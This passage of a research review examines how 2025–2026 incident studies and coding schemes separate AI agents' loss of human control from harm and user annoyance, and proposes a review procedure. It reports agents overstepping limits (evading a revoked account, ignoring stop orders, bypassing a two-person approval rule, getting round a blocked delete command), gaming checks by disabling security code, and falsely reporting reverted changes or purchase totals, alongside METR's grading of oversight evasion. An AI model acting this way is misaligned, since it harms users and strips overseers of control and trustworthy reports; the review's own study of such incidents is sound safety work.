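The agreement between GPT-5.4 and the researchers is low enough to cast doubt on the 90.50%. Suppose GPT-5.4 graded 90 of these 100 episodes "effort or trust only", in line with the full set. It matched the researchers on 64 episodes, so the researchers gave that grade to at most 74: the 64 matches, plus the ten to which GPT-5.4 gave another grade. The share graded "effort or trust only" could therefore be much lower by the researchers' standard. This doesn't show that GPT-5.4 overlooked serious damage, because the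 researchers' other grades could have been milder as well as worse.

The evidence for the 11 episodes is even weaker. If 0.07% is right, a random sample of 100 has only about a 7% chance of containing even one such episode, so we would learn almost nothing about this grade from checking 100.

GPT-5.4 marked only 11 episodes as hard to reverse, so it can't have wrongly marked 1% of the other 16,107, but it could have missed real cases among them. If it missed hard-to-reverse damage in 1% of those episodes, the true number is about 172. If another coder graded the 11 correctly but wrongly marked 1% of the rest as hard to reverse, it would add about 161 false cases, and only 11 of the resulting 172, or 6%, would be real.

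Someone could read all 11 cases in an afternoon and remove the false ones. Missed cases are much harder to find, because even if a researcher read 300 of the other episodes and found no hard-to-reverse damage, a true rate of up to about 1% would still be plausible.

Tang and colleagues also ran the whole process on 500 sessions with a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, and hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2% of episodes. This supports the view that such damage is uncommon in these logs. But 2% of the full set would be 322 episodes, nearly thirty times 11.

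### Developers who catch mistakes

Low damage may be due as much to the developers as to the agents. Tang and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence that the agents are inherently safe, because developers were correcting mistakes before they could spread. Among the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after pushback in 91.49% and corrected itself unprompted in 2.99%.

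The first of those percentages is less striking than it looks, because an episode normally needed pushback to enter the study. More than 90% of episodes also have no visible resolution. The warning is still sensible, because developers in these logs were reading and answering the agent's replies, and a mistake they caught in a minute could continue all night if nobody was there.

The study offers some indirect support. Developers tend to delegate larger tasks to agents that run from a command line than to agents inside a code editor. Damage by command-line agents reached the wider project or outside systems in about 39% of cases, compared with 14% for agents in editors. The two groups also used different agents for different work, so supervision may not explain the gap.

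The same problem affects trends. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell, while broken constraints and false progress reports made up a growing share of episodes. The fall could mean that agents improved, or that developers came to trust them more and checked their work less closely. In the second case, developers would complain less even though they had less control.

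### Words of shock and fear

Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected about 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each post had to mention AI, include an image or a link to a chat, and contain either a term related to scheming or one expressing a reaction such as shock, surprise or fear. An inexpensive model reduced these to 183,420, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored each of the remaining posts from 0 to 9. The team merged duplicates among the 895 posts that scored at least 5, which left 698 incidents. Of those 895 posts, 112 were about Summer Yue's inbox.

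Scheming here means covertly pursuing goals that the user or developer didn't intend. The study also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be covert or misaligned without being both, so openly disobeying an instruction can be enough. A score of 5 means a post has clear evidence of such behaviour and ordinary explanations are less plausible, although the evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor. A score of 9 requires unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour.

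| Score | Incidents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 516 |
| 6 | 152 |
| 7 | 29 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 |

The one incident at 8 was the matplotlib agent's blog post, even though the agent's owner never lost control of it.

No one determines at any stage whether the user could stop the agent or undo what it did. A separate harm scale comes closer because it grades incidents by the response they required, from none to routine correction to outside intervention. But it reserves "irrecoverable" for its highest grade, a global catastrophe, so it has no clear place for a photographer's permanently lost pictures.

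As a result, one incident in the count can differ enormously from the next:

- An agent reportedly recommended a software design that kept the agent at the centre, and later admitted to a "control bias". The user could simply ignore the advice.
- An operator revoked an agent's access to Discord, a chat service. The agent took over another agent's account and kept posting, so the operator's way of shutting it out hadn't worked.
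- An agent published malicious packages to NPM, a public library of code, and carried on after the user told it to stop. It had also caused a login problem that kept the user from removing the packages. This user could neither stop the agent nor reverse its work.

The scoring rules exclude some losses of control as well. Posts that show a clear mundane error score 1, and refusals that follow the developer's intentions normally score 0. An agent that accidentally deleted a museum's only backup would therefore not count, even if the loss were permanent. The agent whose honest refusal left the curator unable to cancel the midnight deletion would not count either.

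In practice, it is hard to keep agents' mistakes out of the data set. It includes Antigravity's deletion of the photographer's D drive, although the paper describes this as the agent misinterpreting an instruction. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that poor comprehension may explain the most damaging cases better than scheming does, and they say that telling the two apart is perhaps the most fundamental difficulty in interpreting their data. The distinction matters much less for judging control, because the photographer lost the files in either case.

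### A small disagreement that decides what counts

Two reviewers independently scored 52 posts to test the rubric. Their agreement was 0.70 on a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against their consensus. With ten possible scores, the weighting penalises a disagreement between scores $i$ and $j$ by

$$w_{ij}=\frac{(i-j)^2}{(10-1)^2}$$

A disagreement between scores of 0 and 9 gets the full penalty of 1, while one between 4 and 5 gets 1/81, or about 0.012. This weighting is reasonable for a general measure of agreement. But the count includes posts that score 5 and excludes posts that score 4, so a disagreement that changes the count can get almost no penalty.

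Of the 698 incidents, 74% scored exactly 5. If half of those had scored 4, the total would be 440. The total by human standards could also be higher, because the model was instructed to choose the lower score whenever it was unsure. Agreement on the 52 posts may not extend to borderline cases, because Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose the posts to include examples of each behaviour alongside posts with no sign of scheming, and clear cases are easier to agree on.

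### What could explain a fivefold rise

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare this with a 1.7-fold rise in posts that passed the first filter and a 1.3-fold rise in posts that combined a mention of AI with a negative reaction. A general increase in complaints about AI therefore probably doesn't account for the whole rise.

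Neither comparison measures how much people were using agents. OpenClaw appeared in November 2025, and several companies released new coding models during the same five months. If people gave agents five times as much work, an unchanged failure rate would produce roughly the rise observed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider use as a possible cause, along with more capable models, a greater tendency to scheme, and changes in what people report. To separate these causes, they would need to know how many interactions gave an agent a chance to scheme, and they can't get that number from public posts.

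A smaller problem is that the dates show when someone posted, not when the incident happened. The paper's appendix lists an October 2025 post that evidently describes Jason Lemkin's Replit incident, which happened in July, before the study period began. The paper counts a December post about the deletion of the production database as a separate incident, although it appears to describe the same event. A few such errors can't explain a fivefold rise, but they show that the count partly reflects later discussion of old incidents.

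### The Loss of Control Observatory

CLTR has continued the work as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. The observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 so far in 2026, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), which cites a CLTR report of 28 August.

According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), the Observatory defines a loss-of-control incident as one with clear evidence suggesting scheming or related behaviour. This is essentially the paper's definition of a "scheming-related incident" under a more alarming name, and it adds no test of what the user could still do. The Observatory still relies on people posting on X. Software developers posted most of this year's cases, and most of the cases caused no significant harm.

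Newspapers took the term "loss of control" literally. ClawBeat's *Sharp rise in incidents of AI escaping users’ control, research finds* (2026) reproduces the Guardian's headline, which describes AI as having escaped. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) refers to systems "slipping their users' control". But the cases include the gym waitlist incident, in which Andrew Bird kept control of his agent. It is hard to blame the journalists much, since CLTR itself chose the term.

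The doubling also looks less dramatic over a longer period. Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 319 incidents in the 32 days from 9 February to 12 March. That is about ten a day, the same rate as in July, though The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) calls July's figure a record. June seems to have been unusually quiet. If the year's total runs to the end of July, the five months before June averaged 240 incidents each. The Observatory may have changed its methods since the paper, so the figures may not be strictly comparable, but they are little evidence that the monthly number had doubled since the spring.

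Eastern Eye also reports that a growing share of incidents fall into higher severity categories. The Observatory rates severity by the degree of deception or misalignment, so the increase means that the agents' behaviour looked worse, not necessarily that users had fewer ways to respond.

### The case for counting warnings

Shaffer Shane and colleagues defend collecting minor incidents by comparing them to near misses in aviation, which can reveal a dangerous weakness before a crash. They also point to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected reactions to medicines. Nobody can verify every report, but a cluster of similar ones is a reason to investigate.

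Such incidents are worth monitoring. When one agent in the data set was blocked from using a command to delete files, it deleted them another way. Anyone who relies on the same kind of block would benefit from knowing that, even if the files were worthless. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that only a small fraction of their incidents were in the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news stories, so without a search like theirs most people would never hear of such cases.

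InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) reports that the Observatory itself cautions that its figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to discuss problems publicly.

However, the argument doesn't justify the name. Aviation investigators keep near misses separate from crashes, and a combined total labelled "crashes" would mislead passengers. The distinction matters here because the researchers want governments to have emergency powers to restrict AI services temporarily. A minister deciding whether to use such a power would need to know whether people could still stop the agents themselves, and a count of scheming-related posts doesn't show that.

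### Deleted code and a $2,400 bill

Al Hasan and Biswas started with 16,586 issues from the GitHub pages of 13 coding models and tools. Three AI models voted on which ones concerned safety, leaving 789, and three people read those and confirmed 547. They removed setup errors, feature requests and bugs that had no effect on operations. They graded severity from 1 to 5 and rated 326 of the 547 incidents, or 60%, as high (4) or critical (5).

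That 60% is far higher than the share of episodes in which Tang and colleagues found any damage to a system, which was under 9%, although both studies concern coding agents. Much of the difference probably comes from how the studies collected cases. A developer can push back by typing "no, the other button", but writing a public fault report takes effort, and Al Hasan and Biswas then discarded reports without operational impact. Neither percentage is the chance that an agent will do serious damage in a given session.

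The severity scale combines operational damage with the effort needed to repair it. Grade 5 is for immediate, irreversible harm, and Al Hasan and Biswas give two examples. In one, an agent deleted more than 3,000 lines of working code, destroying 23 days of work. In the other, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small data set. Without warning the developer, the agent chose a $375-a-month database and duplicated other services. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

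A company deciding which faults to fix first can reasonably group these two incidents, because both caused large losses. But they differ greatly in how much control the operator had. The developer with the cloud bill could have cancelled the database on any day of those six months. The money is "irreversible" only in the way that all spending is, and a refund would leave the developer as well off as before, whereas it couldn't bring back the code lost in the other incident. If a copy of that code survived, however, its owner could restore it in minutes, and the bill would be the more lasting loss.

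On the published facts, this incident is a large realised harm with little or no reduction of the developer's control. The agent failed to mention the price, but it left the developer's billing page and cancel button as they were. One could object that its silence weakened the developer's control by giving the developer no reason to look. That objection would be strong if the agent had hidden the charges or switched off a spending alert.

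The scale can also rank a loss of control too low. One example of grade 3, the grade for silent degradation, is an agent that disabled security code so that failing tests would pass. The developer may keep relying on a protection that is no longer there, like the user whose demo mode switched off the safeguards for three days. Disabling the security code gets a lower grade than the cloud bill, although it could expose the system to anyone who finds the gap.

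A single report often contains several kinds of failure. A developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code to a live service without changing any existing code. It changed a configuration file anyway, which stopped the system from starting, and falsely said it had reverted the change. It also added a component that crashed the service, and an emergency rollback restored the service. The developer's report lists downtime, hours of wasted work, frustration and lost trust. It therefore describes disobedience, a false statement, harm and displeasure, along with a successful rollback, which a severity grade alone can't convey.

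Besides severity, Al Hasan and Biswas recorded data loss in 170 incidents and security breaches in 101, with some incidents in both groups, and classified 134 as destructive operations. These labels are more useful than the severity grades for finding possible reductions of control, but a reviewer would still have to check each case for surviving copies. After training on 100 issues, two annotators reached kappas of 0.93 and 1.00 against the first author's labels, but even consistent labels can fail to distinguish an operator who lost a power from one who received a large bill.

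### Annoyances that enter and losses that don't

Complaints distort a count of lost control in both directions, and the two errors needn't cancel out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agents at a large company cause 200 annoyances and 40 reductions of control in a month. Staff complain about half of the annoyances but notice and complain about only a quarter of the reductions of control, because the rest resemble the shortened backups. The company receives 100 complaints about annoyances and 10 about reductions of control.

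If a manager treats all 110 complaints as losses of control, the count is almost three times too high. If the manager investigates each complaint and keeps only the 10 real losses, the count is only a quarter of the true number, because reviewing complaints can't find losses that nobody complained about.

Changes in complaint counts over time are just as easy to misread. If the company installs a monitor that helps staff notice three-quarters of the reductions of control, complaints about those reductions triple from 10 to 30, although the agents are no worse and the staff are better protected. If staff instead get used to the agents' habits and complain about only a fifth of the annoyances, total complaints fall from 110 to 50, although control is unchanged.

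The search method makes some losses even less visible. An engineer who calmly writes "our agent shortened the backup period, so we changed it back" uses none of the words of shock or fear that Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched for. Their search would also exclude the post if it had no screenshot, and employees may be unable to publish a transcript because it contains confidential work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that the true rate of scheming-related behaviour is almost certainly higher than their data suggest, but they can't tell by how much.

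AI companies can search their own records for cases that nobody complains about. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). That is far more than the Observatory's 1,664, though the two numbers cover different behaviour in different settings, and many of the companies' episodes may have involved no loss of control. Companies can also find only what they have learned to look for. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what AI systems can do.

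## Which coding schemes record control separately from harm and annoyance?

Wang and colleagues' scheme comes closest of the published incident schemes to recording control separately. It has separate labels for people who had no time to stop an agent, people who tried and failed, and people who couldn't repair the result. But some of these labels also cover people who were only annoyed. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the evaluation group METR, grades 44 cases by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, but those grades don't show whether anyone lost control.

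### Five labels for authority and control

Wang and colleagues took their incidents from two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, which list cases that caused harm or drew public controversy. They selected 950 candidates from 3,754 records, checked each against its linked reports and kept 695. They dropped 52 because the agent hadn't caused an actual failure or harm. That rule excludes near misses, and would probably also exclude the incident at the small firm whose agent cut its backups to one day, at least until the firm needed an older copy.

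Five of the twelve labels bear on whether an agent exceeded its authority or people lacked control:

| Label | What it covers | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | The agent did more, or reached further, than the user understood they had delegated | 261 | 170 | 91 | 0.89 |
| Insufficient control | The user couldn't easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 | 0.85 |
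| No timely intervention | People could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect | 60 | 6 | 54 | 0.91 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | Someone tried to stop or override the agent, or to bring in a person, and didn't regain control | 42 | 25 | 17 | 0.91 |
| No effective repair | The people affected couldn't undo the action, correct the result or get a meaningful remedy | 42 | 22 | 20 | 0.79 |

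"Boundary violation" is a nearly adequate label for overreach. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. The label records that he hadn't asked for a purchase and leaves open whether he could have cancelled it. Labeling such cases separately is clearly better than counting every disobedient agent as out of control.

The other four labels concern control. Wang and colleagues applied them 225 times, but these may cover fewer than 225 incidents because one incident can have several labels. They applied all twelve labels 1,142 times, or about 1.6 times per incident.

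Forty-five low-autonomy incidents are labelled "insufficient control", and 54 high-autonomy incidents are labelled "no timely intervention". Each incident has only one autonomy level, so these groups don't overlap, and at least 99 incidents have a control label. The maximum is 225, so between 14% and 32% of all incidents have one.

Even the total of 695 is incomplete. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the records their search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents in the two repositories. All 23 fitted the existing labels, so the omissions affect the counts more than the categories.

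### What changes with autonomy

At low autonomy, the user takes part in each contribution the agent makes. At high autonomy, the agent leads and the user only delegates the task, approves proposals or observes the results. Of the 695 incidents, 453 were at low autonomy and 242 at high.

Boundary violations account for almost the same share of incidents at both autonomy levels, 37.5% and 37.6%. "No timely intervention" accounts for 1.3% of low-autonomy incidents but 22.3% of high-autonomy ones. We would expect this if agents mostly overstep in similar ways but high autonomy lets them finish before anyone can react. In one high-autonomy case, an attacker's routine-sounding request led a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records, and the system logged the export only after the data had left.

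Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from the differences in counts. Their incidents span a decade, and the high-autonomy ones are mostly recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer systems. Journalists may also find a nine-second deletion more newsworthy than a slow one.

The two levels are also too broad for judging control in a single case. A case counts as high autonomy whether the user approves a plan before the agent starts or sees only a summary afterwards. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these users differ in what they could still have stopped.

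### How much the agreement figures show

The kappas in the table are high, and two coders also agreed closely on the autonomy level (0.95). But the check covered 139 incidents, and a label as rare as "no effective repair" would have applied to only about eight of them. If each coder used that label eight times, kappa would be about 0.87 if they agreed on seven incidents and about 0.73 if they agreed on six. The difference between 0.79 and 0.91 could therefore be due to one or two incidents.

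The coders then split the other 556 incidents, so most labels depend on one person's reading. The check is still good evidence that the definitions are clear, but the examples suggest that "insufficient control" often means something weaker than its name implies.

### The journalist who could close the window

In February 2023, a journalist spent two hours trying to get Microsoft's Bing chatbot to return to ordinary search tasks. The chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Wang and colleagues give this as an example of insufficient control, although they also point out that he "could close the window". He had good reason to be unsettled, but he could have stopped the chatbot at any time by closing the window, and nothing would have continued without him.

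Wang and colleagues deliberately include such cases as a baseline for seeing how failures change when a system does more on its own. Replit's agent wiped Jason Lemkin's live database, and that incident has the same label. Both systems carried on despite the user's instructions, but the chatbot only produced more text.

This is a sound reason for a study of autonomy. It also means that the 81 incidents don't show that 81 people had lost control.

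The Bing case arguably belongs there anyway, because the journalist couldn't redirect the chatbot. The eventual remedy was a cap on session length, which gave users no better way to steer the chatbot. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that people need controls between handing over a task completely and switching the agent off.

Being unable to redirect an agent matters more when more would be lost by stopping it. The journalist could close the chat and search somewhere else. A museum curator whose agent is halfway through moving the catalogue to a new server might be left with two incomplete copies if she stopped it, so being unable to redirect it would be a serious problem. The label would be more useful with a note of which ways to intervene still worked and what would have been lost by using them.

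A German man's Amazon Alexa began playing loud music at 2 am while he was away from home, and he couldn't stop it from his phone. The music continued until his neighbours called the police, who entered the flat and unplugged the device. His case has the same label and autonomy level as the journalist's Bing case, so the published categories don't distinguish someone with no working control from someone who could leave at any time.

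"Intervention or handoff failure" has a similar problem. Users of the companion chatbot Replika reported that it kept making sexual advances after they rejected them, and sometimes made more. This can be distressing, and their objections didn't stop it, but they could presumably leave the conversation. At an Australian telecoms company, a bot kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Closing a window wouldn't have helped the staff, because technicians were already on the road.

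The incident reports often contain the missing detail. Wang and colleagues observe that people who regained control generally did so from outside the conversation, through the police, an administrator or a second device. A coder could record how they regained control and how long it took.

### Lacking a power and losing one

These labels record that a person lacked a means of control, whether or not they would otherwise have had one. For example, Apple Intelligence summarized BBC News alerts about a darts semi-final in a notification that a player had won the championship, before the final had taken place. Nobody could have checked the notification before it went out, so the case counts as "no timely intervention", as does the deletion of PocketOS's database.

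But Apple's feature never had such a check, and a reader could find the real result in seconds. At PocketOS, the agent's action left the founder without the recent copies he would otherwise have used.

Wang and colleagues would reply that the missing check is a design failure, and that people need a way to intervene whoever is responsible for the gap. That is useful for designers, but a reviewer also needs to know whether the agent removed a power, somebody else removed it, or nobody ever provided it, and the label is the same in all three cases.

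Some losses of control may also fall outside the five labels. While fixing a bug, Amazon's Kiro agent used elevated access inherited from an engineer to bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It took a service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours, and no second person had the chance to refuse the change. Wang and colleagues use this case to illustrate "overextension of delegated authority", a label they gave to 44 incidents, so a researcher who searched only for "insufficient control" could miss it.

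"No effective repair" covers undoing an action, correcting a result and obtaining a remedy. Its examples include the photographer's deleted drive, the stranger removed from a gym waitlist, the journalist whose false criminal record kept reappearing in Copilot and OpenAI's refusal to correct a public figure's date of birth in ChatGPT. The photographer needed a surviving copy of his files, while the public figure needed someone at OpenAI with the authority to make a correction. Combining these cases hides whether a person had lost the power to reverse something or to contest it.

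A label can also be based on incomplete facts. Wang and colleagues write that Antigravity's deletion left "nothing left to restore from", but according to another report, the photographer had most of his work on a second drive. A label about repair may need to change when such a copy is discovered.

Better source records would help with much of this. Neither repository records how many actions separated the last human input from the harm, whether the agent had to pass a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the outcome, or who suffered from it. Wang and colleagues recommend adding these fields.

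### METR's catalogue of deliberate overreach

METR's catalogue largely separates loss of control from operator displeasure. An incident qualifies if an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention, whether or not the user complained.

METR collected the 44 incidents for its Frontier Risk Report, which covers an assessment in February and March 2026. Eighteen came from METR's own tests of what models can do, and companies shared two anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes on its models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR believes most of these 24 happened in real use. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

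METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) gives each incident one grade for overreach and another for deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope and boundaries, for example by breaking out of an isolated test environment or using resources it wasn't meant to have. Deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or hide evidence, such as lying to the user or discouraging an investigation.

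Both scales have four tiers, ranked by how much oversight is needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task. Higher up, it subverts routine security or monitoring. In the highest tier, it resists people who are investigating it or trying to shut it down.

METR uses Claude Opus 4.7 to rank incidents within each tier. The model scores overreach by how hard it would have been for a human to do the same thing, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably. Seven of the incidents come from Opus 4.7's own system card, so the model may be scoring its own behaviour. Any leniency would have a limited effect, because the score can move an incident only within its tier.

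### What routine monitoring could have caught

METR found elements of both overreach and deception in 25 of the 44 incidents. In five, the agent took active steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. But no agent took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its transcripts or other logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught all 44.

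This is reassuring about the known cases, but the way METR found them makes such a result more likely, because an agent that had erased its traces would probably never have entered the catalogue. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or catch.

The proportions aren't rates of misbehaviour either. METR had found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests and chose the 18 that seemed most interesting after a quick review.

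Operators can also catch an agent without stopping it. OpenAI's staff had an early warning about their agents' message board and let the evaluation continue. At PocketOS, a monitor that read the logs every minute would have found the deletion only after it was complete.

### The control needed and the control lost

Suppose an agent in a laboratory test gets past the routine monitor and copies files to a spare computer. The researchers find the copies that afternoon and wipe the machine. The agent's overreach would get a high grade because it defeated ordinary security, even though the researchers stopped it and undid what it had done.

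METR's catalogue would exclude an agent that misunderstood a request and deleted a museum's only backup, because the agent didn't knowingly exceed its task.

METR's scale suits its purpose of judging how dangerous agents' behaviour could become. The catalogue highlights incidents whose severity approached what an agent would need to set up a small "rogue deployment" (copies of itself running outside its developer's control). METR considers agents far from able to sustain such a deployment against a determined effort to shut it down. The grades can help someone designing a monitoring system decide what it must withstand, but they don't show what the people involved in an incident could do, so a reviewer still has to establish that separately.

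METR says it adds incidents as it finds them. The total was still 44 after the Hugging Face breach, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, so METR had apparently not yet added that breach. At the time, METR was asking AI companies to track such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

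### What each scheme records

A coding scheme can also separate control from harm by recording what happened to the safeguards. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the public site for the registry that Kumar and colleagues describe, records whether a safeguard existed, whether it held, and whether a real party suffered harm. Readers can use it to find incidents in which a safeguard failed but no one was harmed. But public reports often lack the information needed for more detailed coding. Kumar and colleagues left the agents' tool privileges out of their main analysis because too few records included them.

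The table compares eight other schemes. "Yes" means coders record the item separately. "Mixed" means the item is only part of a broader label or score, or affects which cases the scheme includes. "No" means neither applies.

| Scheme | Displeasure | Authorisation | Action potential | Realised harm | Ability to stop | Ability to contest | Ability to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mixed | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Mixed | Mixed |
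| METR (its two scales) | No | Yes | No | No | Mixed | No | No |
| Yan | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Mixed |
| Tang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Mixed | No | No | Mixed |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Mixed | Mixed | No | Mixed | No | No | Mixed |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Mixed |
| Bouke | No | Yes | No | No | Mixed | No | No |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | No | Mixed | No | Mixed | Mixed | No | No |

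A field rated "yes" can still have other problems. For example, Wang and colleagues have three labels for stopping an agent, but one of them still includes the case of the Bing journalist. Bouke's scheme is rated "mixed" because it records whether a barrier blocked the agent and whether the agent stopped itself, but neither shows whether a person could have stopped it.

Yan's codebook separates the most items and is the only one that records action potential on its own. But Yan coded alone and didn't check for consistency. Wang and colleagues coded many more incidents and did a proper agreement check, but they didn't separate what an action could have done from what it did.

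None of the eight schemes has a separate field for whether people could contest an action or whether they could undo it. Yan's measure of repair comes closest to recording whether they could undo it, but it grades how much recovery work people documented, so it has no separate grade for losses that nobody could repair. To count people who couldn't contest what an agent did, a researcher would have to start with the 42 "no effective repair" incidents and reread the reports on each one.

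## In what order should a review ask its questions, and on what evidence?

A review should first establish what people could do before and after an agent's action, then record the damage, overreach and displeasure. A reviewer who starts with a furious message or a large bill may assume that somebody lost control and look for evidence to confirm it.

The procedure below combines several sources and has not been tested as a whole. Most of its evidence requirements come from Ezell and colleagues, and its rule for gaps in the record comes from Bouke. The question of harm comes late because knowing the outcome can influence the other judgements. Yan rated each coding agent's action before classifying the outcome for the same reason.

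1. **Name the person whose control is at issue.** If an action affected several people, answer the remaining questions separately for each of them.
2. **List that person's means to intervene, contest and reverse just before the action.** Include only means they could realistically have used. A stop command is worth little to someone who doesn't know its wording.
3. **Choose a baseline.** This is normally what the person could have done if the agent had not taken the action. If a museum's IT contractor was about to go on holiday anyway, the curator would have lost his help with or without the agent.
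4. **List the means the person had afterwards, with the time and cost of using each.**
5. **Attribute each change** to the agent, the software around it, its permissions or the operator's own decisions. Several of these may have contributed.
6. **Record harm, overreach and displeasure in separate fields.** None of them alters the earlier answers.

If the person had fewer or weaker means afterwards than under the baseline, and never chose to give them up, they have lost some control. The review decides who was at fault after this comparison, because people can lose a power no matter who was at fault. Otherwise, an operator who accepts the blame might conclude that there was no loss to record.

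A reviewer can answer any of the questions with "unknown". Suppose the museum's backup software lists a copy of the photographs, but nobody has tried to open it. A reviewer who writes that the curator can or can't restore the photographs is guessing.

When a second coder reread the 22 incident reports in Bouke's study, the two coders agreed in only 55% of cases on whether the agent could have completed its task within its limits (a kappa of 0.33). In almost all the disagreements, one coder read a definite answer into the report and the other chose "unknown". Reviewers should therefore write "no" only when they have evidence for it, and "unknown" when the record has no evidence either way.

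### What evidence each question needs

| Question | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|
| Whose control? | Account records and a list of everyone the action reached |
| What could they do before? | Permission settings and software version on the day, working stop commands, backup schedule, complaints procedure |
| What is the baseline? | Scheduled jobs and the state of each tool before the agent used it |
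| What could they do afterwards? | Timestamps of stop attempts and of the agent's later actions, backup records, a recovery test |
| What caused the change? | Full action log, the source of the agent's access, a history of changes to the software |
| What else happened? | Bills and damage reports, the original instructions, messages and complaints |

Reviewers should save the logs first, because suppliers may delete them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and normally stored nothing for some approved customers who had agreements to that effect. A firm that discovers a shortened backup period six weeks after the change may find that the supplier has deleted its record of it.

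Users have other evidence. Ezell and colleagues point out that users may know which accounts and permissions they gave an agent even if the developer doesn't. They also suggest that companies publish redacted logs and keep complete ones for investigators, because logs often contain private information.

Timestamps show whether an attempt to stop the agent worked. If the agent's last deletion came two seconds before the curator's stop message, the message arrived too late to help. If forty more deletions followed the message, the attempt failed. The reviewer has to check that the phone and server clocks agree, because they can easily differ by a few seconds.

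A recovery test should use a copy of the system so that it can't overwrite recent work. The person whose control is in question should run the test with their own login while someone else times it.

A complaint alone can show that someone was displeased, roughly when they noticed the problem, and what they thought they had asked for. A reviewer needs other evidence to conclude that a deletion is permanent or that a stop command is broken, because the person complaining may not know about a surviving copy or may have typed the wrong phrase.

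When attributing an incident, it helps to look beyond the last mistake, as aviation investigators do. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which Ezell and colleagues cite as a model, sorts causes into four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that led to it, poor supervision and the influence of the wider organisation. An agent's written reasoning can help explain the act itself, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision.

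Public reports need a few more facts for other people to learn from them. Bouke asks that they state whether the task was possible within the agent's limits, whether the agent had a way to stop, and what allowed the action. Reports should also give the dates of the incident, its detection and the company's disclosure. The gap between those dates shows how long affected people went without a chance to respond.

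### The $31 eggs

In 2025, a Washington Post columnist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. According to his account, which NZ Herald republished, he had logged the agent in to grocery services that held his credit card details, and he then walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, he got a phone alert for an Instacart purchase. The eggs, delivery, fees and tip came to $31.43.

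He had two ways to intervene before the purchase. According to OpenAI, users could take over the agent's browser at any point, but that was little use to someone who had left the agent unattended. The agent was also supposed to ask for confirmation before buying anything, but it didn't ask.

When the agent went ahead, the columnist lost his only practical chance to refuse this purchase, so a reviewer should record a small reduction in his ability to intervene. The reduction was also brief, because he could presumably take over the browser or log the agent out before it bought anything else.

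We don't know whether he could reverse the purchase. He doesn't mention trying to cancel the order or get a refund. Instacart's order record, with the cancellation deadline, would help settle this.

OpenAI told him that the agent had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that the software let a purchase go through even if the agent failed to ask. Both the agent and the design around it therefore contributed to the loss.

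The remaining fields are simpler. The harm was at most $31.43, less whatever the eggs were worth to him. The agent overreached, because he had asked it only to find eggs and it bought them. He was clearly displeased. The receipt is still useful evidence, because the agent reported the total as $19.68 instead of $31.43.

### The bot with an unusable off switch

The evidence about the Australian telecoms bot is much weaker. The AI Incident Database entry *Australian Telco’s Incident Management Bot Excessively Sent Technicians in the Field* lists only one report, by a writer who claims to have seen the project up close but doesn't name the company. Bouke's grading system gives its lowest grade to cases known only from a blog or the press.

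That report, the AI Incident Database's *A Lesson Worth $11 Million* (2020), describes a bot that the company launched in early 2018 to handle every network fault customers reported. The bot could fix a fault remotely, send a technician or refer the case to a person, but it sent far too many technicians.

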